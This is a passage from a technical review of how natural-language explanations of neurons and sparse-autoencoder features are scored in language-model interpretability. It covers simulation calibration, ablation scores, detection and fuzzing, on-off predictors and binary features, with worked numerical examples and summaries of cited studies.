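Percentile matching instead gives each prediction the true activation with the same rank. If a prediction of 6 is higher than 99.9% of the simulator's predictions for a feature, it becomes the activation that is higher than 99.9% of the feature's real ones. With $F_n$ for the share of predictions at or below a value and $F_a$ for the same share of true activations, the conversion is

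$$g(\hat n) = F_a^{-1}\big(F_n(\hat n)\big) .$$

This method can fit a curved relationship between predictions and true activations. In the example, it turns 5 into 2 and 10 into 8, which is exactly right, though four tokens are too few to test it. It also doesn't need each prediction to be paired with a true activation, so the two sets can come from different text. This is useful because recording activations takes much less compute than simulating them.

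Percentile matching usually produces a curved conversion, so the result depends on whether the researcher converts before or after averaging over the simulator's probabilities. The order makes no difference if the conversion is a straight line. Suppose the simulator gives 50% probability to 0 and 50% to 10, and the conversion turns 0 into 0, 5 into 0.5 and 10 into 8. Averaging first gives 5, which converts to 0.5, while converting first gives 0 and 8, which average to 4. OpenAI's code stores the whole distribution as well as the average, so researchers can convert each possible value before averaging.

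Percentile matching assumes that the simulator's ordering is correct, while a fitted line allows for errors. If the true activations in the example were 0, 0, 8 and 2, so that the simulator had ranked the two active tokens in the wrong order, percentile matching would give an R-squared of −0.67 and the best-fitting line would give 0.17. Percentile matching gives the predictions the same average and spread as the real activations, so R-squared equals $2r-1$, where $r$ is the correlation after matching.

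| Correlation | R-squared with a fitted line | R-squared with matched percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.147 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When the correlation is below 0.5, predictions with a perfectly realistic distribution have a larger squared error than predicting the feature's average on every token. Most of OpenAI's neuron explanations scored well below that. A fitted line avoids this extra error by shrinking every prediction toward the average. At a correlation of 0.147, its predictions have only 15% of the real spread, so it rarely predicts strong activations. Percentile matching keeps the realistic pattern of a feature that is usually off and occasionally strongly on, but it often predicts the strong activations on the wrong tokens.

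Both methods depend on the text used for calibration. For the simulator that marks 80% of active tokens and 1% of inactive ones, suppose the feature's activation is 8 whenever it is on. The best prediction for a marked token is then 6.1 in the mixture of strong and random excerpts, but 0.7 in random text. A line fitted on the mixture would therefore predict activations almost nine times too high for marked tokens in random text.

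Calibration can't separate tokens that the simulator gave the same prediction. If the simulator predicts 5 for both a token with an activation of 2 and one with an activation of 8, every conversion gives both tokens the same value. With predictions of 0, 0, 5 and 5 for activations of 0, 0, 2 and 8, the best conversion leaves the predictions unchanged, and R-squared is only 0.58.

Simulators seem to miss most distinctions between weak and strong activations. In EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations*, Llama 3.1 8B received explanations of Gemma 2 9B features that were active on a given token, and predicted the strength of each from 0 to 9. The correlation with the true strength, binned on a similar scale, was between 0.16 and 0.21 depending on the kind of explanation and extra information. At 0.21, a fitted line would account for about 4% of the variation. The model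 also used low and high numbers more often than middle ones.

Those correlations are much lower than typical simulation scores because the test leaves out inactive tokens. On ordinary excerpts, a simulator can get a respectable score by predicting roughly where a feature is active, even if it predicts the strength of the activation very poorly. This is a more serious problem for converting predictions into real units than the choice between fitting a line and fitting a curve.

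### Putting the predictions back into the model

OpenAI's stricter test, the ablation score, compares the subject model's next-token probabilities with and without the simulated activations. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\Vert\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\Vert\,m(x)\big)\big]} .$$

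Here $m(x)$ stands for the model's output probabilities on text $x$, $s(x)$ for the neuron's simulated activations and $\mu$ for its average activation over all tokens. AvgJSD is the divergence averaged over the tokens in the text. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they change it as much as fixing the neuron at its average.

This test requires converting simulated values back into real units. For the "community" neuron in OpenAI's prompts, which peaks at 2.84, a simulated 7 corresponds to an activation of about 2. Inserting 7 directly would push the neuron to two and a half times its peak, and the resulting damage would come from the missing conversion, even if the explanation were excellent.

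Bills and colleagues found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for the ablation score, according to Atkinson and Feucht. This makes sense because, when a substitution changes the output only slightly, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If the output were equally sensitive to the neuron on every token, the ablation score would be about equal to R-squared, which becomes $r^2$ when the predictions are rescaled with a fitted line. Correlation would then rank explanations in the same order but make the weak ones look better than they are. A correlation of 0.8 would correspond to an ablation score of about 0.64, and one of 0.147 to about 0.02.

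The output is more sensitive on some tokens than others, so the two scores can rank explanations differently. Correlation depends mostly on the strongest activations, but Oikarinen and Weng found that these account for little of a neuron's total causal effect. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that even a high-scoring explanation only describes a correlation and leaves out the neuron's downstream effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's explanations by intervening in the model and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

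Replacing one neuron is also a mild test, because the rest of the network still works normally. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replaced a whole set of features at once. They trained a transcoder on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. This one had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active on any token. For each feature, Llama 3 8B read an explanation and some text, then rated how strongly the last token fitted the explanation. Paulo and Belrose averaged the possible ratings, weighted by probability, and converted the averages with percentile matching, separately for each feature. They then kept the 32 highest values and put them back into the model.

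With every feature simulated, the model predicted text about as well as a version of Pythia trained on only 10–15% of the data. Setting the layer's output to zero did about the same damage, so by this measure the 32,768 explanations together recovered roughly none of the layer's contribution. Without calibration, the model's predictions were far worse, close to those of a model with hardly any training. Using explanations to simulate a sparse autoencoder in the same layer gave similar results.

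The main problem was the number of false alarms. Paulo and Belrose point out that even a simulator that is right about 99% of inactive features would wrongly predict that about 320 of them are active on each token, ten times the number that should be. The simulator was actually right about around 80% of inactive features, which would mean more than 6,000 false alarms per token. Percentile matching sets most of these false alarms to 0, because it forces each feature to be off as often as it really is. But it also sets many correct predictions to 0, since the simulator often rates false alarms as highly as real activations.

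The calibration was short of data. Paulo and Belrose could measure the true activations on 10 million tokens but simulate only 10,000, which took 327 million predictions. A typical feature is active on about one token in a thousand, so its conversion for active tokens depended on about ten simulated values. With 1,000 tokens it would depend on about one, and the results with that sample were much worse. When they used the true activations from the test prompts as the target distribution, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer set to zero. This shows that better calibration could help, but the test used information that a real replacement wouldn't have.

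These results separate two kinds of error fairly well. The gap between the calibrated and uncalibrated models comes from values with the wrong distribution, and a conversion can correct much of that error. The remaining gap between the calibrated model and the original transcoder comes mainly from predicting the wrong features, and finer integers would do little to reduce it.

### Why a 7 means different things for different features

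When activations are divided by a neuron's maximum, a 7 stands for 70–80% of that maximum. For the Pythia-12B neuron that peaks at 2.48, a 7 means an activation between 1.7 and 2.0. For the neuron that peaks at 61.8, it means one between 43 and 49, and even a 1 is more than twice the first neuron's peak.

This means the integers can't be compared directly across features. A token with a 7 from one feature and a 3 from another doesn't necessarily activate the first more strongly. Adding predictions across features, or keeping the 32 highest, gives too much weight to features with small maxima. A rule such as "active above 5" sets a different threshold in real units for every feature. Paulo and Belrose therefore had to convert the predictions back into real units before selecting the 32 highest.

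Pooling features can also lower the correlation, even when each feature's own correlation is high. In the four-token example, each of the two features scores 0.97 by itself. If a researcher puts all eight tokens into one list, with the true activations in their original units, the correlation falls to 0.67 because the tenfold difference in scale counts as prediction error. Computing a correlation for each feature and averaging the results avoids this.

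Correlations calculated separately for each feature still aren't perfectly comparable, because they depend on how often the feature is active. On random text, a simulator that marks 80% of active tokens and 1% of inactive ones gets a correlation of 0.26 for a feature active on 0.119% of tokens, and 0.59 for a feature active on 1%. A researcher who ranked features by score might conclude that the rarer feature has a worse explanation, even though the simulator recognizes both equally well.

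A different unit would make some of these comparisons possible. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measures each neuron against its own behavior on ordinary input instead of its maximum. If $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's average and standard deviation on that input, an activation $x$ becomes

$$z = \frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0} .$$

The change accounts for differences in neurons' usual level and variation. One neuron might average near 0 and another near 3, and their activations might vary by tenths or by tens. A raw difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron that varies by tenths but negligible for one that varies by tens.

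Wilam applied this to OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, and to elements of the Python language such as the `for` loop. One set of generated prompts uses the element in its normal role, and another uses the same word elsewhere, for example in a comment. Each neuron's entry in the profile is its average $z$ on the first set minus its average $z$ on the second. An entry of 2 means that the neuron's average activation is two of its ordinary standard deviations higher when the word has its normal role. These numbers need no rounding because no language model writes or reads them.

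Wilam defines "ordinary" activation by measuring $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ separately for different kinds of token and different parts of the prompt, because a neuron may behave differently on a keyword near the start than on a variable name twenty lines later. Coarser groupings changed which neurons were identified as responding. He also draws every set of prompts twice and uses the difference between the two resulting profiles as a unit of noise for measuring other differences between profiles.

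The standard deviation used to scale a neuron's response changes as the model trains, so the standardized response can grow merely because the neuron's ordinary variation has shrunk. Wilam therefore uses the standardized values to identify which neurons respond, and keeps the raw differences to measure the size of a response across training.

For dense neurons, the standard deviation over all tokens is a more stable unit than the maximum, because it depends on many tokens instead of one. It suits sparse features less well, because it mostly reflects how rare the feature is. If a feature is active on 0.119% of tokens, with exponentially distributed activations that average 1 when it is on, its standard deviation is only 0.049. A typical active token is then about 20 standard deviations above average. If the feature were active ten times as often, with the same strengths, a typical active token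 would be only about 6 standard deviations above average. A standard deviation over active tokens alone would avoid this dependence on rarity.

Standardizing only shifts and rescales values, so it doesn't change a single feature's simulation score. It also doesn't recover anything that rounding removed. It would help researchers compare predictions between neurons if they calibrated the predictions first.

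### Correlation in recent work

Researchers still use Pearson correlation despite these problems, partly because many alternatives are worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested 18 metrics with two sanity checks. A sound metric should give a lower score when an explanation's predictions miss correct labels, and when they include extra, incorrect ones. Only five metrics passed, including Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, which uses the same formula as Pearson without subtracting the averages. The other three suit yes-or-no labels.

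*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used correlation in a study with crowdworkers because tests on the inputs that most activate a neuron show only whether the explanation covers those inputs, not whether it also fits weaker activations or matches many inputs that don't activate the neuron. Human judgments are expensive, so in the supplement to the conference version, Oikarinen (2026) settled on three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, with an expected error in the correlation of around 20–25%, depending on how the ratings were combined. For small differences between explanations, that error could easily matter more than the rounding of activations.

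NeuronScope (Liu et al., 2026) uses correlation both to grade explanations and to improve them. It splits a neuron's behavior into several meanings and writes an explanation for each. GPT-4o's prompt then includes the earlier explanations and their scores. It proposes eight revisions per round for up to five rounds, and the system keeps the best. To produce the scores, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B simulates the activations on held-out text. Liu and colleagues tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models.

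| Model | Score without revision, by layer | Score with revision, by layer | R-squared of a fitted line at the revised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.30–0.44 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.32–0.35 |

Revision raised the score by 0.05–0.10 in every layer. Some of this gain may come from choosing the highest of up to 40 noisy scores, if the same text was used both to choose and to compute the final results. Some may come from wording that suits this particular simulator.

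Because they scored with correlation, Liu and colleagues could use one simulator for three model families without converting any units. As the last column shows, even the revised explanations leave more than half of the variance unexplained after the best linear conversion. The scores are good enough to guide a search for better wording, but the predictions are still far from able to replace the neurons' real activations.

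## Scores that keep only whether a feature is on or off

Detection and fuzzing avoid the problem of units by ignoring activation strength. A language model called the scorer reads an explanation and answers yes-or-no questions about text, so activations of 0.3 and 8 both count as "on". This effectively reduces the 0–10 scale from eleven levels to two.

### How detection and fuzzing work

Detection tests whether an explanation identifies the texts that activate a feature. Paulo and colleagues collect short texts in which the feature is active on at least one token, and random texts in which it is never active. The scorer reads the explanation, some worked examples and five texts in shuffled order. It returns a list such as [1, 0, 0, 0, 1], where 1 means it predicts that the text activates the feature. The score is the fraction of correct answers over equal numbers of active and inactive texts,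 so random guessing scores about 0.5.

Fuzzing tests whether the explanation identifies the right tokens. Each text has double angle brackets around some tokens, either ones where the feature is active or ones where it is zero. The scorer should answer 1 only if every bracketed token fits the explanation. In one worked example, the explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". A text with brackets around "tight end" gets a 1, while one with brackets around both "defensive" and "to the" gets a 0.

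The detection prompt has two oddities that may lower its scores. It repeats fuzzing's instruction to judge whether tokens are mislabeled, although no tokens are marked in a detection text. Its football example labels a text about a defensive end 0 and a text about tackles and a guard 1, although nothing in the explanation distinguishes the two.

Fuzzing and detection scores reveal different faults. One feature is active mostly on words like "is", and its explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a scorer can easily tell that a bracketed "is" fits it. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because most texts contain such a verb whether or not the feature is active.

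### Costs and agreement with simulation

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of using Llama 3.1 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 texts each. The table also includes their embedding score, for which a small model turns the explanation and the texts into vectors and ranks the texts by similarity to the explanation.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost of 100,000 features | Rank correlation with simulation | Rank correlation with human ratings |
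|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 4,000 | About $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | – | 0.60 for simulation overall |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | – | – |

The real difference in cost may be larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama, but similar fuzzing and detection scores. A researcher who wants good simulations might therefore pay $31,500 for Claude's all-at-once simulations instead of $676 for Llama's fuzzing.

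Fuzzing ranks explanations much as simulation does, even though it discards activation strength. Paulo and colleagues think this is because simulating a sparse feature mostly means finding the tokens where it isn't zero. When the two scores disagree, the missing strength may not be the reason. For example, an explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The simulator had to predict which parts of an address activate the feature, whereas the fuzzing scorer only had to distinguish bracketed pieces of addresses from bracketed ordinary words.

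The human ratings can't show whether activation strength matters. Raters chose among four options, ranging from an explanation unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. None of the options concerned how strong the activation was, so predicting strength well would not have helped a simulator.

In Paulo and colleagues' tests, scorers did worse on weak activations, especially when the explanation came only from the strongest examples. This problem would barely lower a correlation score, because weak activations contribute so little to the correlation. In detection and fuzzing, a weak example counts as much as a strong one, so discarding strength can make a score more sensitive to weak activations if the test includes them.

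### How much variance an on-off predictor captures

Paulo and colleagues justify yes-or-no scoring by arguing that, because features are so sparse, a binary predictor could capture most of a feature's variance. This predictor would output the feature's average non-zero activation when the feature is on, and 0 otherwise.

To test this, suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and its active values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The variance over all tokens is

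$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = p(1-p)\,m^2 + p\,s^2 .$$

The left-hand term comes from switching between off and the average active value. The right-hand term comes from differences among active values, which an on-off predictor can't capture. Writing $c$ for $s/m$, the share of variance captured by a predictor that is always right about on and off is

$$\frac{1-p}{1-p+c^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{1+c^2} \quad \text{as } p \to 0 .$$

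Sparsity helps less than claimed. If the active values are exponentially distributed, $c$ is 1, and the predictor captures 33% of the variance when the feature is on half the time. That share rises toward a limit of 50% as the feature becomes rarer. For a rare feature, the predictor captures "most of the variance" only if $c$ is below 1.

| $c$ | Share of variance captured, rare feature | Correlation with true activations |
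|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.89 |
| 1 (exponential) | 50% | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.45 |

In the exponential case, knowing exactly when a feature is on or off gives a correlation of 0.71. Flooring activations to the 0–10 scale gives 0.97 or 0.92, depending on the maximum. By this measure, going from eleven levels to two loses far more than going from continuous values to eleven levels. The loss looks smaller in bits, since strengths take up only about a third of the message in Ayonrinde and colleagues' GPT-2 example.

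Papers on sparse autoencoders rarely report $c$ for real features, though some synthetic benchmarks assume a value. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) draws the strengths of active features from a log-normal distribution with $\sigma = 0.25$, which makes $c$ about 0.25. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) draws them from a normal distribution, with its own mean and spread for each feature, and sets negative draws to zero. The remaining positive strengths always have $c$ below 1. For example, if the normal distribution is centered on 0, $c$ is 0.76 and the on-off share is 64%. Both benchmarks assume the low $c$ that the argument depends on, so they are not evidence that real features have it.

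Two papers on real models come closer to a measurement. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of a sparse feature is large relative to its mean, but it includes inactive cases in the calculation. Over all tokens, that ratio is $\sqrt{(1+c^2)/p - 1}$, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active and $c$ is the same ratio computed over active values only. For the Neuronpedia feature about records, it would be 29 if every active value were the same and 41 if the active values were exponentially distributed. A large ratio therefore mostly shows that the feature is rarely active.

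*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports informally that activation distributions often have several peaks, especially in early layers. This can raise or lower $c$. If half of a feature's active values are 1 and half are 5, $c$ is 0.67 and the on-off share is 69%. If 90% are 1 and 10% are 10, $c$ is 1.42 and the share is only 33%. Different peaks may also have different meanings, in which case the activation's strength would indicate which meaning applies.

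Measuring $c$ would be cheap. If $\bar a$ is a feature's average activation over all tokens and $q$ is its average squared activation, then

$$\frac{1}{1+c^2} = \frac{\bar a^{\,2}}{p\,q} .$$

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* already plots how often features are active and their average squared activations, so only the plain averages are missing.

A better defense of on-off scoring is that current explanations go wrong mostly in identifying which tokens are active. The earlier simulator marks 80% of the active tokens and 1% of the inactive ones, for a feature that is active on 0.119% of tokens with exponentially distributed strengths. If it predicts one fixed strength for every marked token, its correlation with the true activations on random text is 0.19. Knowing the exact strength of every active token it marked would raise the correlation only to 0.26, assuming its false alarms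 were spread over the same range of strengths. Marking exactly the right tokens, still with one fixed strength, would raise it to 0.71.

### Where "on" begins

For a sparse autoencoder, zero is the natural boundary between on and off, but it isn't the one that preserves the most variance. Suppose a rare feature with exponential strengths counts as on only when its activation exceeds $t$ times its average active value. Knowing which tokens pass this threshold captures a share of the variance equal to

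$$\frac{(1+t)^2 e^{-t}}{2} .$$

| Threshold | Active tokens counted as on | Share of variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Above half the average | 61% | 68% |
| Above the average | 37% | 74% |
| Above twice the average | 14% | 61% |
| Above four times the average | 2% | 23% |

The best threshold is the average active value, which treats 63% of the active tokens as off. A simulator that answers only yes or no would therefore get a higher correlation by ignoring weak activations (0.86) than by finding every active token (0.71). A high threshold works well for approximating the activations, but it would be a poor choice for checking whether an explanation covers everything the feature responds to.

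A single threshold for all features also undercounts those that activate weakly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counts a feature as on when it exceeds the median of all positive activations in the autoencoder. Suppose an autoencoder has only two features, which are active equally often and have exponentially distributed activations with means of 1 and 10. The threshold is then about 1.8, so the weaker feature counts as on for about a sixth of its active tokens and the stronger one for about five-sixths. Setting each feature's threshold as a share of its own maximum would avoid this, but the threshold would then depend on a single extreme token.

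Zero is a less natural boundary for GPT-2's neurons, which are rarely at exactly zero.

### Highly scored explanations as yes-or-no claims

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of OpenAI's best neuron explanations, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, and set the boundary between on and off at zero. It treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the explanation and on nothing else.

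The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, and each went into a sentence. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each phrase fit the explanation. A phrase counted as on if the neuron's activation was above zero on any of the phrase's tokens.

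On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the explanation (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two and is high only if both are high, was 0.56. Explanations taken from other neurons scored 0.00. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

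The low recall may be partly due to the threshold, because a faint activation on an unrelated word counts as a full error. The threshold can't explain the precision, though. More than a third of the fitting phrases had no positive activation, and a higher threshold would only have increased that number. The researchers also fitted a simple classifier to each neuron's activations, which in effect chose a threshold for that neuron, but F1 rose only to 0.60. Most of the errors therefore seem to be real faults in the explanations.

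F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation scores. This is weaker evidence against simulation scoring than it looks, because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and differences within such a narrow range may be mostly noise. The more important question is how explanations with so many errors scored above 0.8.

According to the paper, OpenAI's mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts rarely exposes an overly broad explanation. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts have only a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake, however precisely the activation values are recorded.

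*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows with two sanity checks that detection has the same weakness. One check randomly removes half of the correct labels, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The other adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably in more than 90% of cases.

| Metric | Noticed missing labels | Noticed extra labels |
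|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation on strong and random inputs | 88% | 60% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive ones. Detection uses equal numbers of each, so its score is also balanced accuracy. AUC is the chance that a random active input ranks above a random inactive one.

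Balanced accuracy is insensitive to overly broad explanations when features are rare. Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of texts, and its explanation fits all of those and an equal number of inactive texts. Half of the matches are then wrong, but the wrong matches make up only about 0.1% of the inactive texts. Balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, while F1, computed at the texts' natural frequencies, falls from 1 to 0.67. A test with 100 random inactive texts has a 90% chance of including none of the wrong matches.

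Computing F1 on equal numbers of active and inactive texts doesn't solve this, because extra labels affect F1 only if they appear in the sample. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing inactive texts from features with similar directions, so that the scorer has to tell closely related texts apart.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also measures more directly what is lost when activation strength is discarded. It uses units whose correct explanation is known, such as the outputs of an image classifier, and checks whether each metric scores correct explanations above incorrect ones. A perfect metric gets 1. Pearson correlation averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for F1 and 0.80 for balanced accuracy. The paper suggests that reducing activations to on or off loses valuable information, and that no single threshold suits all neurons. The loss is moderate, and may differ for sparse features, which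 have a natural zero.

### Training features that have no strength

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) made the features themselves either on or off. They were concerned that many features make sense only at high activations, and that the exact strengths might contain hidden, uninterpretable information. For example, one feature in the small language model SmolLM2-135M was active mostly inside Python documentation when its activation was in the top 70% of its range, but in unrelated text when its activation was lower.

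Some transcoders have been trained to set the features with the largest values on each token to exactly 1 and all others to 0. For these features, $c$ is 0, so an on-off predictor captures all of the variance.

On SmolLM2-135M, the binary features' fuzzing scores matched or beat those of ordinary features when every feature counted equally. But the binary transcoders reconstructed the model's activations less accurately, and inserting them into the model damaged its predictions more. They also produced more features that were on very often. In one layer, the most frequent was on for more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no ordinary feature was on for more than 10% of the dataset. When each feature was weighted by how often it was active, ordinary features scored slightly higher.

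Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information usually carried by weak activations had moved into these very frequent features. Their results fit that explanation but don't prove it. The results also suggest that activation strength carries information the model needs, since removing it made reconstruction worse. Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary coders for most purposes.

The results were more favorable to binary features on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B. Their fuzzing F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for ordinary features. After weighting by frequency, the scores were 0.80 and 0.66, respectively. This comparison used only one training run of each kind, so it needs repeating.

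A third test used small classifiers trained to recognize concepts from a few features. After both kinds of transcoder were trained further, the binary ones did better by 2.5 to 7.4 points in three of the four layers tested, and worse by 5.1 points in the first layer. Knowing which features are on can therefore be enough to tell whether a concept is present.

A high on-off score doesn't prove that an explanation is good. One binary feature's explanation, the verb "search" and its variants, got perfect detection and fuzzing scores. Yet the feature was off on several uses of "search" close to the ones that activated it. The scores didn't reflect this because the test used random inactive texts, which rarely contain the word.

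### Classifiers that use on-off features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, discarded activation strength only after the autoencoders had been trained. They used existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 models and summed each feature's activations over all the tokens in a text. They then set the feature to 1 if its total was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. A logistic regression classifier used these values for tasks such as detecting toxic text or attempts to bypass a model's safety training.

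The on-off version with all features included outperformed both word counts and a classifier on the model's last internal state. It roughly matched the best version that kept strengths, which used only the 50 strongest features on each token, though in some settings the version with strengths did slightly better. Converting features to on or off after selecting the strongest 20 or 50 per token could lower performance.

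Little is lost with the full set of features, probably because a classifier can combine thousands of them, and which ones are on reveals a lot about a text. The classifier also penalizes large weights, which favors features with large values. Turning every feature into 0 or 1 removes that advantage, so some of the benefit of doing this may come from putting features on a common scale. Rescaling the features without rounding them would test this.

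The scores also keep some information about strength, because the threshold applies to a feature's summed activation across tokens. A feature with activations of 0.3 on each of four tokens becomes 1, while a feature with a single activation of 0.9 becomes 0. Gallifant and colleagues say the result shows whether a feature was triggered above zero, but their formula requires a total above 1. These two criteria can easily give different results for short texts and weak features.

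### Similar scores for trained and random models

A useful score should show that a trained language model contains more meaningful features than an untrained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They explained 100 features from each autoencoder, scored the explanations with fuzzing and detection, and reported the AUC.

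The scores were often similar, especially for the largest model. In a control, a trained model received a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so a word no longer had a consistent representation. The control's scores were close to chance.

A likely reason is that every occurrence of a word in a random network normally starts from the same vector, so the word can remain recognizable after passing through random layers. A feature that detects one word is then easy to explain. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models tended to respond to fewer distinct tokens than features from the trained ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than features in earlier layers, but this didn't happen in the random models.

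Discarding strength probably isn't the main reason the scores fail to separate trained models from random ones. A simulator that predicts values from 0 to 10 would also do well on a feature that responds to one word, because the explanation identifies the right tokens. Strength would help separate the models only if it followed a describable pattern in trained models but not in random ones, and if simulators could predict that pattern. They predicted strength poorly in the EleutherAI test described earlier. Running simulation on the same features would test this more directly, but Heap and colleagues used scores that take less compute.

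Fuzzing is sensitive to some kinds of randomness. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, an autoencoder whose own weights were random got a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained one. A good score therefore shows that a feature's active tokens follow a pattern that words can describe, but not that the language model learned the pattern.

### When explainers and scores disagree

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people find out why explanations fail. They took 16,384 features from an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and collected explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They gave each explanation fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. Three experts sorted features into five categories, including "well-explained" and "noisy activation", meaning the examples that activate the feature have no coherent pattern. A classifier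 based on their judgments sorted the remaining features.

For comparison, an automatic method sorted the features using score cutoffs and the similarity between features. On a reference set of 233 features, its average F1 across the five categories was 0.36. Individually, the experts scored 0.37–0.41, with the classifier's labels included, and combining all three gave 0.62. The automatic method found only 10% of the noisy features and labeled 58% of them well-explained, while the experts found 67–87% of them. The reference labels are considered judgments by one of the researchers and a language model, not known truth.

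The automatic method's cutoffs may account for some of its failures. It accepted an explanation if its average score was above 0.35, although the paper gives 0.5 as the score for random guessing. Of the three experts, one disregarded the scores, another said they had little influence, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgment because of them.

Discarding strength could contribute to the problem with noisy features. If a feature has a clear meaning when strong and none when weak, a single on-off score mixes the two. An explanation that fits only the strong half of the active examples and rejects everything else would still get 0.75 on detection. Unlike a feature with no pattern, this one would have a pattern at high strengths, and scoring each range of strengths separately would reveal it without predicting exact values.

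Other failures are unrelated to how strongly a feature activates. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another responded only to "state". Each explanation was accurate, but an expert judged the split between the two features to be arbitrary. A score computed for one feature at a time cannot detect this, however many activation levels it uses.

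Rounding is also a poor explanation for why the three explainers disagreed. Llama received 20 examples spread across activation strengths, while the GPT and Gemini explanations came from Neuronpedia, which had used different inputs. Differences in the examples, prompts and models could each have caused the disagreement. To isolate the effect of rounding, Kim and colleagues would have had to give the same explainer the same examples with and without precise activation values.

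## What weak and strong activations mean

Rounding an activation matters only if its size means something, and what rounding hides depends on that meaning. Suppose a feature responds strongly to Arabic text and weakly to various other text. The weak responses could be noise, or interference from concepts that the network stores in overlapping directions. They could be fainter or less certain cases of the same concept. Or they could come from a second concept that never activates the feature strongly.

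### Ratings across the activation range

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They focused on one autoencoder with 4,096 features and left out 460 features that were never or almost never active. A neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if researchers look only at the examples that activate it most strongly. The team therefore divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them.

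One author rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. He formed a hypothesis from the whole range and from the words the feature makes more likely to come next. He then scored each interval out of 14 for how confident and specific the hypothesis was and how well the evidence fitted it. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 means he couldn't form a hypothesis.

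Intervals of stronger activation fitted the hypotheses better. Many features were consistent over their whole range, but others were consistent only over the top 60% and quickly became harder to interpret below that. The top 60% of a feature's range may contain few of its active tokens. In the earlier exponential example with 1,000 active tokens, it contains only 5% of them.

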